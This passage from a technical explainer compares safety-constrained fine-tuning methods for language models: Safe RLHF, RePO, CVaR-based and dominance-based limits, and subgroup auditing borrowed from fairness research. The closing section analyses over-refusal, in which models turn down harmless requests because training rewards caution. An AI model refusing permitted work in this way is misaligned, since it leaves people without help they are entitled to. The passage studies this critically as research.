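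However, the rectified penalty may not explain the whole difference. Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of that one change, but on Llama-3.2-3B they trained RePO's policy with a learning rate 2.5 times as high as Safe RLHF's. They also scaled the reward part of RePO's updates down to a twentieth and list no such setting for Safe RLHF. On Alpaca-7B, they compared RePO with a Safe RLHF model that Dai and colleagues had trained earlier.

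The 516 prompts come from five sets, and the results vary widely between sets, which can't be seen in the overall figures. The table shows the share of Alpaca-7B's answers that GPT-4o rated safe.

| Prompts | Before training | Safe RLHF | SACPO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF test set | 48% | 81% | 69% | 94% |
| Malicious instructions | 16% | 66% | 61% | 85% |
| Controversial topics | 20% | 50% | 81% | 68% |
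| Hateful speech | 20% | 43% | 64% | 67% |
| Physical safety | 16% | 22% | 33% | 49% |

Safe RLHF's overall rate of safe answers was 51%, but its rate was 81% on the kind of prompt it trained on and 22% on physical safety prompts. The physical safety set contains requests with dangerous premises, such as a request for a reason to hold soda in your mouth for an hour to remove plaque. RePO did better than Safe RLHF on all five sets, but half of its answers about physical safety were still unsafe. A strict limit on the training prompts doesn't guarantee safety on other kinds of prompts.

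### Fairness gerrymandering

Fairness researchers had found a similar weakness in limits on broad groups. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that approves black men and white women and rejects everyone else. If the four combinations of race and gender are equally common, it approves half of each race and half of each gender, even though it rejects every black woman and every white man.

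| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The classifier satisfies demographic parity for race and for gender, yet it rejects every black woman and every white man.

Adding a limit for each intersection soon becomes impractical, because d yes-or-no attributes can define 2^d groups. With 20 attributes, that is about a million. Kearns and colleagues replace the multiplier player with an auditor, an algorithm that searches for the group with the largest violation. They measure a group's violation by

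(group's share of the population) × (difference between its rate and the overall rate).

The auditor puts the whole penalty on the worst group it finds. The learner then trains a new classifier against the penalties so far, and the auditor searches again. The result is a mixture of classifiers, as in the reduction of Agarwal and colleagues.

The search is itself a classification problem. If a rule based on protected attributes predicts the classifier's decisions better than guessing, the classifier treats the people the rule picks out differently from everyone else. In the example, race alone predicts half of the decisions correctly, which is no better than chance. The rule "approve black men and deny everyone else" predicts 75% of them correctly, which reveals the unequal treatment.

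Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing is about as hard as this kind of learning, which no known efficient algorithm can always solve. In practice they use ordinary regression, which may miss the worst group. Their algorithm whose convergence speed is guaranteed would need about 66 billion rounds on a data set of 2,000 examples, with an accuracy of 0.01 and a failure probability of 5%. They run a simpler version that is guaranteed to converge only in the limit.

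In their follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) tested whether the problem arises without anyone designing it. They used the method of Agarwal and colleagues to train classifiers on four data sets, with limits on false positive rates for individual attributes, and then audited the results. On three of the data sets, these classifiers had much larger subgroup violations than those trained against the auditor. On the fourth, the law school data, the limits on individual attributes were nearly enough.

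The stricter requirement reduced accuracy, but often only moderately. On Communities and Crime, the largest violation fell from 0.026 to below 0.005, while the error rose from 12% to 16%. For a group that makes up a tenth of the population, the gap would fall from 26 percentage points to less than 5. On Adult, training had not converged after about 180,000 rounds. All these figures are for the training data, so they exclude any additional violations on new examples.

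Kearns and colleagues also checked the auditor by brute force, using only two protected attributes and 400 possible groups. The largest violation fell from 0.028 to below 0.0028 in 1,300 rounds, so the imperfect auditor was good enough in this small case. During those rounds, the bias switched from one set of communities to the other and back, which is one more reason not to release the last classifier just because it is last.

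### An auditor for prompts

For a language model, the groups would be sets of prompts. A developer could label each prompt by harm category, language, user group and form of request, then train a classifier to predict from these labels which answers people will judge harmful. Suppose 2% of all answers are harmful, but the classifier identifies a group, such as role-play requests about drugs in one language, for which 30% are harmful. The next round of training should then penalize harmful answers to those requests more heavily. Testing on the five prompt sets above is a crude version of this audit, with groups the researchers chose in advance.

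Red-teaming does part of an auditor's job, and it can find prompts that no data set contains. The Beaver team trained on successful attacks, but Safe RLHF still placed a single limit on average harm over all prompts. An auditor would add a separate penalty for each group of prompts on which the model is too harmful. The limit would be simpler than in fair classification, because a developer wants harm to be low in every group rather than equal across groups.

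Someone must still be able to define the groups before seeing the answers. Kearns and colleagues point out that no imperfect classifier can be fair to every possible subset of people, because one subset is the people it misclassified. Likewise, the prompts that led to harmful answers always form a group with a harm rate of 100%.

Separate limits also require much more data, which is the same small-group problem as in the fairness theorems. To show with 95% confidence that the overall rate of harmful answers is below 1%, a developer needs about 300 random prompts, none of which gets a harmful answer. Doing this for all of Safe RLHF's 14 harm categories at once takes about 560 prompts per category, or 7,900 in total. Covering the same categories in ten languages takes about 790 prompts for each of the 140 combinations, or 110,000 in total.

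Kearns and colleagues reduce this burden by multiplying each gap by the group's size. The amount of data needed then grows roughly with the number of attributes instead of the number of groups. But a limit of 0.01 on this measure allows any gap for a group that makes up less than 1% of the population. Needing less data does not justify this if the small group is people asking about self-harm.

### Limits on the worst answers

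A limit on the tail needs no categories. The standard measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst share a of answers. One can compute it as

CVaR_a(C) = min over η of { η + E[max(C − η, 0)]/a }.

For the five answers with costs of −1, −1, −1, −1 and 3, the worst fifth has an average cost of 3, and the worst two-fifths have an average of 1. At a = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average. Setting η to zero shows that CVaR is at most E[max(C, 0)]/a, where E[max(C, 0)] is RePO's penalty, so reducing the penalty also lowers this limit on the average cost of the worst answers. In the example, at a = 0.2, the limit is 0.6/0.2 = 3, which equals the CVaR.

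In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2025), Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues use CVaR with a single reward and no separate cost model. Training begins on full batches, so the policy sees successful answers, then gradually narrows to the lowest-scoring prompts. They trained two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, to continue film reviews positively and online comments without toxicity. In the GPT-2 experiments illustrated in the paper, the method scored higher than ordinary RLHF, especially on the most negative or toxic prompts.

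One of their examples shows that focusing training on the worst cases can improve a score while making the text less coherent. A review calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off at "The acting". The ordinary RLHF model's continuation scored −1.50. The risk-averse model wrote that the acting "was fantastic and I loved" and scored 0.69, although this contradicts the rest of the review.

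The right value of *a* depends on the use, since a medical assistant needs more caution than a tool for writing fiction. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains one policy that takes *a* as an input, so a developer can change *a* without retraining. In tests on models of up to eight billion parameters, this policy performed about as well as policies trained separately for each value. Using *a* to adjust the model's parameters controlled risk more reliably than stating *a* in the prompt. However, the objective takes the worst answers to each prompt and then averages over prompts, so a good result on one prompt can still offset a bad one on another.

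### Comparing whole distributions

Chittepu, Niekum and two other colleagues go further and compare the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. Ideally, the new policy would have a lower cost at every quantile: its median answer would be safer than the reference's median answer, its worst 1% safer than the reference's worst 1%, and so on. This relation is called first-order stochastic dominance. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, introduce a method based on it, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), with the constraint

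∫ w(q) · max(Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q), 0) dq ≥ κ.

Q(q) is the cost at quantile q, and w(q) sets how much each quantile matters. Putting all the weight on the highest quantiles gives a CVaR constraint. Training adjusts a multiplier λ, as in Safe RLHF.

The constraint requires enough total improvement but allows some quantiles to get worse. Suppose the reference has our five costs, and a new policy has four answers at −15 and one at 8. With equal weights, the gains are 4 × 14/5 = 11.2, so the policy meets the κ of 10 used in the experiments even though its worst answer has become more harmful, which is another case of safety compensation. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the chosen risk measure improves by the gains minus any losses at other quantiles, here 11.2 − 1 = 10.2. If no weighted quantile gets worse, the risk measure improves by at least κ. They report that the losses typically shrink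 toward zero during training, but the constraint doesn't ensure this. A CVaR weighting on the worst fifth would reject this policy.

The experiment compared Qwen2.5-3B trained with seven weightings against Safe RLHF under an average limit of −10. The table shows five of the weightings. The cost model classified 93% of Safe RLHF's answers as safe. For HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini chose the less harmful of two answers. The results are averages over three runs.

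| Weighting | Safe answers | HarmBench: RAD wins | HarmBench: Safe RLHF wins | Helpfulness against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38% | 40% | Similar |
| One quantile | 88% | 40% | 32% | Lower |
| CVaR | 97% | 29% | 25% | Lower |
| Power | 96% | 30% | 21% | Similar |
| Exponential | 96% | 28% | 20% | Similar |

The equal weighting did no better than Safe RLHF. The power and exponential weightings, which rise smoothly toward the worst answers, gave the best balance. The differences on HarmBench are modest, and CVaR's four-point lead is smaller than the variation between runs.

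The CVaR result is also direct evidence that the average can mislead. The CVaR policy had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but gave fewer unsafe answers, so a developer choosing by average cost would have picked the one that was harmful more often. New methods still use the average. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, from some of the same researchers four months later, calibrates λ to an average limit.

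Tail limits also need more data than average limits. In a batch of 128 answers, the worst 5% is only six or seven answers, so the estimate that guides each update is noisy. Even a test set of 4,000 prompts has only 40 answers in the worst 1%.

### Refusing harmless requests

The opposite error is over-refusal, in which a model turns down requests it could safely answer. Average limits can cause it by rewarding caution beyond what safety requires. This may be one reason Safe RLHF refused ordinary factual questions more often than two other methods did in the 2025 tests by Liang and colleagues.

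RePO removes this reward but is more sensitive to false alarms from the cost model. An average limit lets safe answers offset an occasional false alarm, whereas under a strict limit every false alarm adds to λ, and the policy can avoid the penalty only by changing the answer. The cost model may make many such errors, as Safe RLHF's did in the test by Pandit and colleagues.

Peng and colleagues did not test RePO on harmless requests, so the small gains in reward don't show that it avoids over-refusal. Their results on Llama-3.2-3B give some reason for concern. RePO's average cost was 5.5 points lower than Safe RLHF's, and its share of safe answers was 15 percentage points higher. If only those additional safe answers had changed, their cost would have had to fall by about 37 points on average. So many answers that were already safe probably became more cautious too.

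If a developer adds a limit on refusals of harmless requests, a model that refuses everything no longer meets all the limits, and perhaps no model does. Suppose that 10% of the people who ask a question intend harm, and nothing in the text distinguishes them from the rest. If the model refuses a share q of these requests, it helps someone do harm in 10% × (1 − q) of cases. Keeping this below 1% requires refusing more than 90% of the time, which violates a 5% limit on refusals. Raising the multipliers can't resolve this conflict. The developer has to relax a limit, find information that separates the two kinds of user, or train the model to give a partial answer that helps most people without enabling harm.
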